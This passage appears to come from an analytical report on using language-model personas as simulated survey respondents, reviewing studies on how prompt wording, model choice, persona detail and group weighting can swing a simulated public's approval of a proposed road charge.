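Researchers had found signs of these problems before Cummins measured them. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, summarise a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated answers matched some totals in a real survey but differed in their variety and in the relationships between variables. Also in 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers depended on the order and labels of the options.

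In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested two more recent models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave the models profiles of real respondents to a US survey and asked questions on subjects such as the death penalty and gun permits. When they ran the same prompt twice to measure chance variation, 1.1 per cent of Sonnet's answers and 2.6 per cent of Haiku's changed. Reversing the order of the answer options changed 9.8 and 10.8 per cent. Rewriting the profile from bullet points into a sentence with the same facts changed about 9 per cent. On questions from the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, reversing the options changed 14.3 per cent of Sonnet's answers and 22.6 per cent of Haiku's.

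*Measuring the Machine* (2026) put each of its World Values Survey questions to models in 6 to 20 paraphrases. The distribution of answers sometimes changed with the capital letter in "God", with British or American spelling, or with a negative in the question. The models also picked some answer labels more readily than others, such as "somewhat important" over "moderately important". If the same is true of labels such as "somewhat acceptable", a designer could raise support for the road charge by changing only the answer labels.

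*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) recorded a large shift in the share of simulated people who say yes, though the question was about behaviour rather than opinion. The study compared personas with respondents to a Korean media survey, which described short videos as an "OTT service", an industry term for video delivered over the internet. Simulated use of short videos fell sharply, even though nearly all the personas said they used YouTube. Randomising the order without changing the wording recovered 26.7 percentage points and left a gap of 9.7.

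The researchers could not test the alternative wordings on real people, so they don't know whether Koreans would have reacted in the same way. People are sensitive to wording too. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) notes that survey researchers have long measured the effect by giving different versions of a question to different halves of a sample. A simulation would be a poor copy of the public if it ignored wording, but also if it reacted to differences that people would overlook or reacted much more strongly than they do.

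The wording that introduces the persona also has effects. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) drew nine common types of prompt from 47 earlier papers. A prompt could tell the model directly who it was ("You are a Hispanic woman"), ask it to think of such a person, or give the same facts as an interviewer's questions and a respondent's replies. It could state race and gender outright, state them under category labels, or imply them with a name such as Ms. Garcia. They tested every combination on five openly available models.

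The way a prompt presented a persona made a large difference to how the models described themselves in free text. When an English prompt asked OLMo-2-32B to think of, for example, "a Hispanic woman", the model wrote 98.8 per cent of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in a language other than English. When the prompt gave the same description as an interview, the model wrote none of them in another language.

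On 100 multiple-choice survey questions, the effects were much smaller. For the best model, the average Wasserstein distance from real answers was 0.12 in the interview format with stated race and gender, and about 0.14 with most other prompts. Random answers would have scored 0.25. Interviews brought four of the five models closer to real opinion. Rephrasing the same type of prompt mattered less, and it made a statistically significant difference to this distance in only two of the five. Lutz and colleagues kept the answer options in a fixed order, so their figures exclude the effect of reordering them, which Chen and colleagues measured.

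### Settings that hardly moved the average

Temperature, which swung Cummins's correlation so widely, made almost no difference in a much larger test. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues simulated thousands of respondents to a European survey about artificial intelligence at three temperatures. One of their measures averages five questions about AI's effects and usefulness, mostly at work, on a scale from 1 (unfavourable) to 4 (favourable). For 12,583 simulated people, the averages were:

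| Model | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.96 | 2.96 | 2.98 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.40 | 2.39 | 2.40 |

Individual answers did change with temperature, but the changes almost cancelled out in the average. The correlation between a persona's scores at two temperatures ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 across the measures. This result is more compatible with Cummins's than it seems. An average over 12,583 people is far steadier than a correlation over 85. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also stopped at a temperature of 1.0, while Cummins's most extreme drop came at 1.5, a setting at which models sometimes produce nonsense.

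The scores in the table vary between models but hardly at all between temperatures. The midpoint of the scale is 2.5, so the simulated public was favourable on average with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini but slightly unfavourable with Grok, although all three were given the same people and questions. A designer could therefore reverse the result by switching models, but not by changing the temperature.

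Asking a model to reason step by step before it answers also changed little in a test by Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*. They simulated 100 people's answers to 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. GPT-4o-mini chose the person's real answer 40 per cent of the time on gender and 41 per cent on politics, with or without the reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen 3 changed almost as little. Reasoning had a larger effect only on Meta's Llama 4, whose accuracy rose from 33 to 42 per cent on gender and fell from 35 to 32 per cent on politics.

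Two prompts that are each right 40 per cent of the time can still produce different levels of approval, because their mistakes can go in opposite directions. But Yu and colleagues found another reason to expect some stability. When they had the models first write out arguments for each part of a person's background, the answers became more varied but mostly moved between neighbouring options such as "strongly disagree" and "disagree", a shift that would not change a yes-or-no verdict.

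Further training on real answers can also make models less sensitive to wording. In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) had another model write four additional versions of each prompt with the same meaning. Models without this training gave noticeably different distributions of answers between versions, while the trained models changed very little. But the training required answers from between 1,000 and 4,000 real respondents, and a designer who has already asked that many people about the road charge has less need of a simulation.

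### From changed answers to a changed verdict

Chen and colleagues' flip rates look like shifts in approval, but they are only upper limits on them. Suppose a new prompt moves a share *u* of the personas from no to yes and a share *d* from yes to no. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = u + d, \qquad \text{change in approval} = u - d$$

With a flip rate of 10 per cent, approval can rise or fall by up to 10 points, or stay the same. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, 1,000 personas would produce a net change of about 1 point. A much larger change requires more flips in one direction than the other, which would happen if the model favoured the first option and the designer listed "yes" first.

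Huang and colleagues' results can also give a limit in points. They measured the difference between two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence *J*, which is 0 when the two are identical. Whichever options count as approval, the difference in approval can't exceed a bound that depends only on *J*:

$$|A_1 - A_2| \le \sqrt{2J}$$

For untrained models, the average *J* between two phrasings was between 0.0085 and 0.0245, depending on the survey and on how carefully the prompt was written. The average change in approval was therefore at most 13 to 22 points before training, and at most 3 to 7 points after it. The true changes were probably much smaller, since *J* also counts movement between two degrees of agreement. These limits are compatible with the assumed standard deviation of 4 points for the road charge but can't confirm it.

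A charge with 48.6 per cent approval is 1.4 points short of passing, and reversing the answer options could close that gap. When the result is this close to the pass mark, a single configuration provides very little evidence about the constituency. At 75 per cent approval, a change of wording alone would seldom overturn the result, though a change of model still might.

Small changes would matter more with some models. Lutz and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 put more than 99.9 per cent of the probability on a single answer in 88 per cent of cases. It often got a group's majority view right but gave the minority view almost no probability. Suppose every simulated group answered the road charge question unanimously, with its majority view. Only urban residents would approve, and the total would be 30 per cent. If mentioning the buses then raised suburban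 approval from 48 to 51 per cent, the whole suburban group would change its answer and the total would jump to 80 per cent. Personas with varied life stories would soften this effect, but a designer who described each group in a line or two could come close to it.

Asking the model for the probability of each answer, instead of a single answer, is a partial remedy. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this brought the simulated totals much closer to the real ones on both surveys, but smaller models often failed to return usable probabilities. On the World Values Survey, 40 per cent of Haiku's replies were unusable, as were 85 per cent of those from the smallest Llama model. The designer then has to decide whether to drop those personas, ask them again or count them as refusing consent, and each choice can give a different total.

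Averaging over many phrasings is another remedy, and in *Measuring the Machine* it gave steadier results than any one phrasing. For the road charge, it should cancel much of the accidental effect of a capital letter or an unusual label. It would not remove a leaning that the model shows under every phrasing. If all twenty versions mention the buses, the average will also include the full effect of mentioning them.

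## What does the designer decide by filling in the personas?

The designer decides which details a persona includes, as well as how to word them. A census can supply the age, sex and region of a rural resident, but not whether she trusts the regional authority, drives into the city every week or has a son with asthma. Any of these could change her answer on the road charge. The designer can leave such details out, have a language model invent them, or copy them from the records of a real person.

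### Where the details come from

The simplest persona contains only demographic facts. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) prints a typical prompt, with one line each for sex, age, education and income. For a richer version, the researchers gave a model the same four facts, told it that it was a creative writer, and asked for a realistic description of 120 to 150 words, with details such as a name, race, occupation, family situation and most memorable experience. Race was not among the four facts, so the model had to choose it.

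Anthology, the method behind the survey platform *Anamnesis* (2026), works in the opposite order. A model first writes life stories several paragraphs long. A model then answers multiple-choice questions about each narrator's demographics, and the researchers pick the stories whose answers fit the population they want to simulate. Age and sex will match the target, but the model still determines everything else in the story.

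A silicon sample is meant to take its mix of backgrounds from outside data, but here the model supplies part of the mix. Let *m* stand for the census facts and *z* for the details that a model adds. Then

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_m P(m) \sum_z Q(z \mid m)\,Q(\text{answer} \mid m, z)$$

Only $P(m)$ comes from the census. Both factors marked *Q* come from a model. Even a model that correctly predicted how every kind of person would answer would produce the wrong total if it generated the wrong mix of people.

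In the road-charge example, 30 per cent of rural residents approved. Suppose that half of the rural personas drive into the city every week, and that 10 per cent of those drivers approve, compared with 50 per cent of the other rural personas. If a model writes new life stories in which only one in five rural personas drives in weekly, rural approval rises to 42 per cent and total approval rises from 48.6 to 51 per cent. The charge now passes, although every persona has the same age, sex and region as before, and the approval rates among weekly drivers and other residents haven't changed.

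### A million invented Americans

*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures what happens as a model writes more of the persona. The researchers began with 1,000 bare personas for each US state, drawn from census data on how age, sex and race occur together. A model then expanded these in three ways. The first added facts such as income, education and occupation, chosen from the Census Bureau's categories. The second added those facts plus open-ended entries on matters such as political affiliation and leisure. The third turned the bare persona into a free description without a template. The researchers used six openly available models to produce about a million personas.

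The personas voted in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. In one run for 2024, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and answered for them. The bare personas came closest to the real result. As the share of model-written content grew, the simulated electorate moved left, until every state voted Democratic in an election that Donald Trump won. It drifted the same way for 2016 and 2020, even though those results were probably in the model's training text.

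To find out whether a single model was responsible, Li and colleagues had each model answer for the personas that the others had written, and they report the same kind of bias throughout. Instructions to stay neutral and avoid stereotypes made no substantial difference. But one model outside the six, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right when it simulated the 2020 election. So the leftward drift is common among these models but not inevitable, and a designer who wanted a conservative public could look for a model like Yi-34B.

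The shift also appeared on questions that have little to do with parties. On 20 questions about climate, shopping, education, entertainment and technology, personas with more model-written content increasingly preferred an expensive green car to a cheap one, a humanities degree to a scientific one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Nobody had put these questions to real people, so there was no way to tell which level of detail was right. The researchers therefore also compared the personas' answers with real ones on 500 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center surveys. The fit again depended on the type of persona, more on some of the 15 topics than on others. Li and colleagues conclude that no existing method of writing personas reliably produces realistic opinion for a whole society.

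A small replication with a newer model suggests the same. Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, took personas for nine states from the same collection. With bare personas, GPT-4.1 predicted the right winner in eight of the nine states. With added details such as income and education, it was right in only five, and the Democratic share was higher in every state. But even the bare personas could be far from the real vote shares, which a count of correct winners doesn't show. In California, 98.2 per cent of them voted for Kamala Harris and none for Trump, whereas the real shares were 58.7 and 38.5 per cent.

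### Why the invented people lean left

To find the cause, Li and colleagues scored the tone of the persona texts with a program called TextBlob. The texts became more positive and more subjective as the model wrote more of each persona. Free descriptions often contained words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship or social difficulties. The researchers argue that personas with such positive, emotional biographies give skewed answers, especially on social issues.

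This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by rewriting the same life stories in a gloomier tone and repeating the vote. Tone is also a poor explanation for what happened in Li and Yao's nine states, where the added details were mostly entries in a table. More simply, the model may fill in the facts in the wrong proportions. If it gives too many personas a university degree, or writes "Democrat" under political affiliation too often, it changes the vote before anyone asks a question. A designer could check the degrees against census figures, but it is harder to say how many personas should be proud and community-minded.

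Models also tend to give too much weight to the details in a persona. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that persona attributes explained substantially more of the variation among simulated respondents than among the real people they were matched with. In Bang, Kim and Min (2026), *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, party explained between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much of the variance in simulated answers as in human ones. A designer may therefore determine a persona's view by adding a detail that would only slightly change a real person's.

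One remedy is to write more personas than necessary and discard some. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) describes a filter that compares the personas' questionnaire answers with real people's and by default keeps the 70 per cent that match best. A designer could use the same method to discard personas that oppose the road charge instead, and the remaining life stories would all still read convincingly.

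### Twelve, 76 or 100 per cent for renewables

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) removed details from personas instead of adding them. They used 640 Korean personas from Nemotron-Personas-Korea, balanced by sex, age, education and region. A full persona has demographic facts and a written life story. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) cites the Nemotron personas as an example of the assumption that richer descriptions make simulated people more realistic.

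OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then chose between two positions on each of eight questions from two national surveys. It answered with the full personas, with only four demographic facts, with only the statement that it was a South Korean citizen, and with no persona. The table gives the percentage who chose the position named first.

| Which should come first? | Full persona | Demographics only | "Korean citizen" | No persona | Real people |
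|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, or economic growth | 90 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| Stricter penalties, or voluntary efforts | 43 | 38 | 16 | 18 | 54 |
| Adapting to climate change, or clean energy | 97 | 89 | 19 | 1 | 70 |
| Renewable technology, or recycling technology | 12 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 51 |
| Flexible work, or higher parental-leave pay | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| More childcare, or a better curriculum | 79 | 90 | 98 | 100 | 58 |
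| Tax benefits, or cash for families | 11 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| Easier housing loans, or reserved housing | 98 | 97 | 50 | 49 | 53 |
| Average error, in points | 31 | 30 | 39 | 41 | |

Real Koreans were almost evenly split on whether to put renewable technology first. If the government wanted a simulated public to approve that policy, it would get 12 per cent support with full personas, 76 per cent with the life stories deleted, and 100 per cent with no personas at all.

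The full and the bare personas have nearly the same average error, 31 points for one and 30 for the other, so a designer could defend either version on accuracy and a critic could attack either. On this question the two versions differ by 64 points, compared with an average of 5 on the other seven. The bare personas are closer to the real figure here, but the full ones are closer on penalties and childcare, so a designer can't pick the better version without already knowing what people think about the question.

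Some of the difference between the columns could come from temperature, which was 0 for the full personas, 0.7 for the demographic ones and 1 for the rest. But the full personas still had an average error of 31 points at a temperature of 1, and temperature alone seems unlikely to have moved one answer by 64 points. The form of the question matters more. When the same full personas were given the original survey item, with eight options and a first and second choice, the figure for renewables was 94 per cent instead of 12. With the full personas and the simple choice, the figure for five other models was between 46 and 71 per cent. The 12 per cent therefore comes from one combination of model, persona and question, and doesn't show the effect of life stories in general.

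The life stories did not make the personas as varied as real people either. Under the original questionnaire, two full personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46 to 47 per cent of the time on the three questions Jang and colleagues examined. Two real people with the same four characteristics did so 4 to 8 per cent of the time. The personas also failed to reproduce the differences between groups. In 110 comparisons, such as whether older people support a position more than younger ones, they matched the real direction 49 times and reversed it 51 times, and the other ten were ties.

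Using records of real people doesn't guarantee a better result if the records contain little detail. Jang and colleagues built 498 further personas from the first survey in a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Each persona contained the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Before the simulated debates, the share of personas in favour of resuming construction ranged from 29 to 89 per cent across the six models, compared with 57 per cent in the real panel.

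### When personas leave the average unchanged

Four demographic facts seem to be better than none, since they reduced the average error in the KAIST figures from 41 points to 30. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) found no such gain. The researchers used 31 World Values Survey questions and the records of more than 2,300 Americans who had answered them. Two small open models answered each question with no persona and then with up to eight facts about the respondent, including age, education, income and religion.

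Llama-2-13B chose the respondent's real answer 37.0 per cent of the time without a persona and 36.6 per cent with one. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 39.1 and 39.8 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Random guessing would have scored 27.3 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed on most questions but changed a lot on a few, sometimes for the better. For instance, with personas, both models gave the exact answer more often on confidence in the United Nations. Among demographic groups, the largest shifts tended to occur in the smallest, where chance also has the most influence.

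The two studies may disagree partly because the models are much weaker than GPT-6-sol and partly because the studies measure different things. Among real Koreans, 61 per cent put flexible work first. A model that gives this answer for everybody is right about 61 per cent of individuals but overstates support by 39 points. A model that gives it for a random 61 per cent gets the total right but matches only about 52 per cent of individuals. Personas can therefore improve a total without making the individual answers more accurate, and Taday Morocho and colleagues measured only the individual answers.

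They advise publishing the results without personas next to those with them, and looking at each question and each group separately. For the climate-technology question, that would have put the 100 per cent result next to the 12 per cent result.

Demographic facts may also be the wrong details to add. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) had models predict how people's views would change after they read other people's comments. Removing demographic facts and personality traits from the personas had no consistent effect on accuracy. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 mini matched their best accuracy when given only the person's initial position, the person's familiarity with the topic, and the comments.

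### The case for richer personas

The main argument for richer personas, which Leike also gave for his written backgrounds, is that people with the same demographic traits often disagree. There is some evidence that the extra detail helps. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) cites work by Kang and colleagues in which longer life stories made models more accurate on a test of social attitudes. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) add the practical advantage that a reader can trace each simulated answer to a particular persona and see what might have produced it.

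However, their own measurements mostly favour the short description. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write some personas from scratch, some from people's shopping histories and some from their film reviews, then compared each demographic group's simulated answers with real ones in five US survey datasets. They measured the difference by total variation distance. At a distance of 0.15, simulated approval is off by at most 15 percentage points, whichever answers count as a yes. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, a single demographic fact gave an average distance of 0.151, compared with 0.160 for personas written from scratch, 0.163 for those from shopping histories and 0.169 for those from film reviews. The personas written from scratch were more accurate than the single fact on only one of the five datasets.

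Part of the trouble was that the model had to guess each shopper's or reviewer's demographics, so it put some personas in the wrong group. Other personas came from surveys that recorded respondents' true demographics, and using those demographics to assign the groups improved the fit every time.

Real answers on related subjects helped more. Lee and colleagues also wrote personas from people's demographics and their answers to part of the General Social Survey, then used them to predict the remaining answers. Personas that drew on at least 40 per cent of the questions predicted better than the single demographic fact. With 80 per cent, they were better by between 0.8 and 2 points on the same scale in three separate trials.

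In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used years of earlier answers from a Dutch household panel to predict what 500 of its members said in later surveys. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between simulated and real answers was 0.53 when GPT-5.4 knew nothing about the respondents. It fell to 0.38 with 34 background facts, and to 0.31 when the model also received a summary of past answers and the past answers closest in meaning to the new questions. The share of individual answers predicted correctly rose only from 48 to 51 and then 53 per cent. Jia and colleagues found the personas least reliable on subjective questions that divide people and for respondents with unusual views, and a contested proposal is likely to involve both.

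Li and Yao saw a larger gain on health. Given 33 general facts about each of 100 Americans, GPT-4.1 correctly predicted 59 per cent of their answers on whether modern medical treatments are worth the cost. Adding 30 facts about the same people's health habits and beliefs raised this to 75 per cent.

The case for richer personas is fairly good when the details are real answers on related subjects, and weak when a model has made them up. Even with real answers, the designer still has to decide which subjects are related. For the road charge, the authority could give each persona the respondent's past answers about air pollution or about the price of fuel. Both sets would be genuine, but if models exaggerate whatever a persona contains, the pollution answers would probably produce more approval than the fuel answers.

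Bang and colleagues try to make personas vary realistically without using any individual's answers. Besides demographic facts and a party, each persona receives a level of political engagement, ratings of six values such as tradition and security, and some departures from the party line. For instance, a persona might be somewhat more liberal on taxes than most people who share its politics. A program draws these predispositions at random from fixed odds rather than from measurements of real respondents. Personas with little interest in politics depart from their party most often, in line with a long-standing finding about real voters. A further step raises the probability of each persona's most likely answers, so that they seldom change when a question is repeated.

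This addresses a weakness of usual remedies such as raising the temperature or adding a life story, which make personas less predictable largely by making them answer more randomly. When real people answered the same questions ten days apart, they moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1 per cent of cases. On an open Qwen model, the usual kinds of persona did so in 15 to 18 per cent, and the new ones in 7.4 per cent. When Bang and colleagues compared methods at the same level of consistency, their method came closest to the real correlations between opinions on all three surveys with both open models. On GPT-6.1-Sol, a closed OpenAI model, it did better or worse than the alternatives depending on which human totals the researchers used to adjust the answers.

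That adjustment severely limits the method's use for simulated consent. It shifts the simulated answers to each question until their total matches the total in a real survey, either overall or within each party, so the method needs the approval rate as an input. To use it on the road charge, the authority would first have to ask a sample of residents whether they approve.

In one test, the simulation had to predict a change in opinion without such help. Real people had read a news-style text on crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus and then rated federal spending. The text moved their opinion on its subject by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. On Qwen, personas with only demographic facts and political leanings moved by 0.64, and the richer personas by 0.39 to 0.48. A designer who added a persuasive text to the richer personas' briefing would still get about four times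 its effect on real people.

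## Whose voices are included, and how much does each count?

After writing the personas, the designer still has to decide which groups belong in the constituency and how to combine their answers. In *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) describes three decisions facing anyone who wants an AI system to follow society's views: whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum argues that society has no single overall view on ethics, so the designer can't avoid these decisions.

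A survey could find out whether a rural persona responds to the road charge as rural residents would. It could also count the people who live outside the city, but no measurement could show whether those who seldom drive into the city are entitled to a say. People can still give better or worse reasons for including them, and some philosophers would say that one choice is right.

To set the weights, the authority can count every resident equally, using census figures, or count trips, using a traffic survey. The figures are factual either way, but choosing between residents and trips is a judgement about who deserves how much influence. A designer who says the weights "follow the official traffic data" makes that judgement sound like a technical detail.

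### How far weights can move the total

As the road-charge example showed, moving weight from one group to another changes the total by the share moved times the difference in their approval. Weights therefore have no effect when the groups agree, and they can't move the total outside the range of the groups' approval rates, which for the road charge is 30 to 62 per cent. Changing the wording has no such limit, because it changes the approval rates themselves.

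Jang and colleagues found that reweighting made little difference to their Korean personas. Their balanced set did not have the same mix of people as the population, so for the four environmental questions they reweighted the personas within each demographic group to match the real survey. The average error over 60 group results fell only from 25.0 to 24.2 points. Some individual results may have moved further, but the simulated groups' answers differed too little for reweighting to change much. For example, 13 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women put renewable technology first, so moving a tenth of the weight from women to men would add 0.2 points to the overall share. By comparison, deleting the life stories had changed the answer to the same question by 64 points.

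Most of the error was within the groups, where weighting can't correct it. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) makes the general point that even with the correct mix of sex, age and region, the total is biased if the people in each category answer wrongly.

Weights mattered more on whether the government should put more childcare ahead of a better curriculum. Among the personas, 88 per cent of married people and 60 per cent of single people chose childcare, so moving a tenth of the total weight from single to married people would raise simulated support by 2.8 points. Among real Koreans, single people were slightly more in favour than married people, by 62 per cent to 55, so the same change would lower support by 0.7 points. A designer might have a good reason to give married people more say on childcare, but the simulation would get the direction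 of the effect wrong.

### When simulated groups sound alike

Flattening, the loss of variety in simulated answers, can occur between groups or within them. Flattening between groups makes the weights affect the result less. *Necessary for What?* (2026) compared differences between demographic groups in two surveys with the same differences in models' answers. In both surveys, the median model's differences were about a fifth as large as the real ones. For three in ten of the differences, a researcher relying on the models would have concluded that the groups were less than 5 points apart. Exceptions included a difference between religious groups that the models reversed and one between income groups that they overstated.

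Suppose that the road-charge example's 62, 48 and 30 per cent are the real approval rates among urban, suburban and rural residents, and that a simulation gets overall approval right but shrinks the differences between groups to a fifth of their real size. Approval among the personas is then 51.3 per cent for urban, 48.5 for suburban and 44.9 for rural.

| Designer's change | Total with full differences | Total with flattened differences |
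|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Move 0.05 of the weight from rural to urban | 50.2 | 48.9 |
| Give urban residents all the rural weight | 55.0 | 49.9 |
| Leave the rural group out | 53.25 | 49.5 |
| Mention the buses | 51.6 | 51.6 |

With flattened groups, none of the changes to weights or membership is enough to pass the charge, but mentioning the buses still is, because it raises approval in every group. Flattening also lets the designer make concessions to opponents with little effect on the total. Doubling the rural weight at the expense of the urban one would look like a large concession, but it would lower the total by only 1.3 points, compared with 6.4 if the groups differed as much as real residents do.

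Chen and colleagues found the opposite on questions linked to identity. Among real Americans, political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but in the models they explained 60 to 69 per cent. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 per cent and up to 67 per cent.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the share of variation that a characteristic explains also depends on how much people differ within each group. Suppose two groups of equal size rate a policy from 1 to 5, with averages of 2.9 and 3.1. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1, group membership explains 1 per cent of the variation. If the standard deviation falls to 0.1, membership explains 50 per cent, but changing the groups' weights shifts the overall average no more than before, because the gap between the groups is the same. Shares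 as high as Chen and colleagues' probably reflect wider gaps between the groups as well. On a proposal that people associate with a political party, designers could use weights to steer the result strongly.

Models sometimes get group differences right. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites research on 67,201 people in 74 countries in which models recovered most of the demographic patterns in people's economic preferences, but only about half of the cultural ones. A designer can steer the outcome by looking at the group results before fixing the weights, without knowing in advance which pattern will appear.

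### Including a group without hearing from it

A designer can give a group personas and a fair weight and still misrepresent it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. They recruited 3,200 participants in all, and compared people's answers to nine open questions with those of four models told to speak as people with those identities. On nearly every measure, the simulated answers were less varied than the human ones. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, a hundred answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three. Raising GPT-4's temperature made its answers a little more varied, but at 1.4 the model wrote nonsense and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

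Wang and colleagues attribute this to training. A model learns to produce the most likely text, which favours a group's typical answer over its less common ones. Writers also seldom state their own race or disability, so when a text does mention an identity, the author may well be an outsider. To see whether models had picked up the outsiders' view, the researchers asked some participants to answer as members of a group they didn't belong to, on questions such as what life in America is like for a person with that identity. Across four models and six measures, the simulated White people were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to real White people in 23 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the models' answers for these last two groups also often resembled outsiders' answers.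 For example, when GPT-4 gave its views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it began by saying that it couldn't fully see pictures of crowds at the border.

Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the models' answers closer to those of real Black participants, but a gap remained. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better. But if a model still answers as outsiders imagine a group would, giving that group more weight gives more influence to the outsiders' idea of it.

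Verasight, an American polling company, has compared simulated and real answers in four studies, each using newer models than the last. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. In *Your Polls on ChatGPT*, G. Elliott Morris (2025) reported that simulated answers in the first study missed the real figures for demographic subgroups by an average of 8 points. The statistics blog FlowingData quotes errors from the same study of 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Donald Trump, and 30 points for Pacific Islanders.

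In the fourth study, the company tried to build the strongest simulation it could. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, took 1,000 people from census records, estimated their politics from about 15,000 real interviews, and had GPT-5.4 give the probability of each answer to 16 questions. The average error was 6.6 points for the public as a whole, but 10.4 for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. Within each party, the simulated answers were too close to an even split. This is the reverse of the exaggeration that Chen and colleagues found, possibly because a model giving probabilities can spread them across several answers, while a model giving one answer has to pick one. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the overall error by only a tenth of a point.

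The estimates were more accurate for the public as a whole than for the parties because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. How well they cancel depends on how much weight each party gets. Suppose a simulation understates approval among Democrats by 14 points and overstates it among Republicans by 12. With equal weights, its estimate of overall approval is 1 point too low, but with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 it is 6.2 points too low. A simulation that matches a national poll may therefore become inaccurate when the designer changes the weights, even for good reasons.

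### Five estimates from one Florida poll

Ordinary pollsters choose weights too. In September 2016, Nate Cohn of the New York Times gave four teams the raw answers of 867 people in Florida and asked each to estimate the lead in the presidential race. The statistician Andrew Gelman took part and lists the results in *Trump +1 in Florida* (2016). Three teams had Hillary Clinton ahead, by 4, 3 and 1 points, and Gelman's team had Donald Trump ahead by 1. The newspaper's own pollster had Clinton ahead by 1.

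As HuffPost explained, each team made its own calculation of who was likely to vote, and their judgements differed. Gelman's team adjusted for party registration because the sample contained more registered Democrats than they expected among Florida's voters. Weighting can also give one person great influence. Scientific American describes a national poll from the same election in which one man counted up to 300 times as much as the respondent with the lowest weight.

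Gelman thought the disagreement was smaller than it looked. A range of 5 points in the lead corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points, or about 1 point in either candidate's share of the vote. This is a useful measure of how much weighting choices alone can change a result when competent people with no reason to favour an outcome work from the same human answers. It is much smaller than the spread researchers have produced by changing a simulation's personas or model.

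The pollsters also had a narrower task than a designer seeking consent. They were all estimating how Floridians would vote. Turnout was hard to predict, but the election would show whether their estimates were right, and the law had already settled who was entitled to vote. For the road charge, the authority also has to decide who is entitled to a say.

### Moderators who chose their own juries

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for judging whether online comments are toxic, in which the user explicitly chooses whose voices count. Developers usually train such programs on labels decided by a majority vote among several people, so the program learns the majority's view. Gordon and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each of some 17,000 individual raters would judge a comment. The user fills a twelve-seat jury by race, gender and political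 affiliation. The system then draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating, and takes a middle value as the verdict.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries, and the researchers could analyse sixteen of them. These juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-White jurors found among the original raters and 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary jurors. On average, they changed 13.6 per cent of the verdicts that a standard program had given, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points between moderators. The changes came mostly on divisive comments. Two raters picked at random disagreed 46.4 per cent of the time on comments whose verdict changed and 37.2 per cent of the time on the others, as one would expect if the choice of jurors matters most where people disagree.

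The 13.6 per cent may reflect better predictions as well as the choice of jurors, because the standard program was also a different model. Its predictions about individuals had an average error of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.61 for the new system. Comparing two juries on the same system would have separated these effects.

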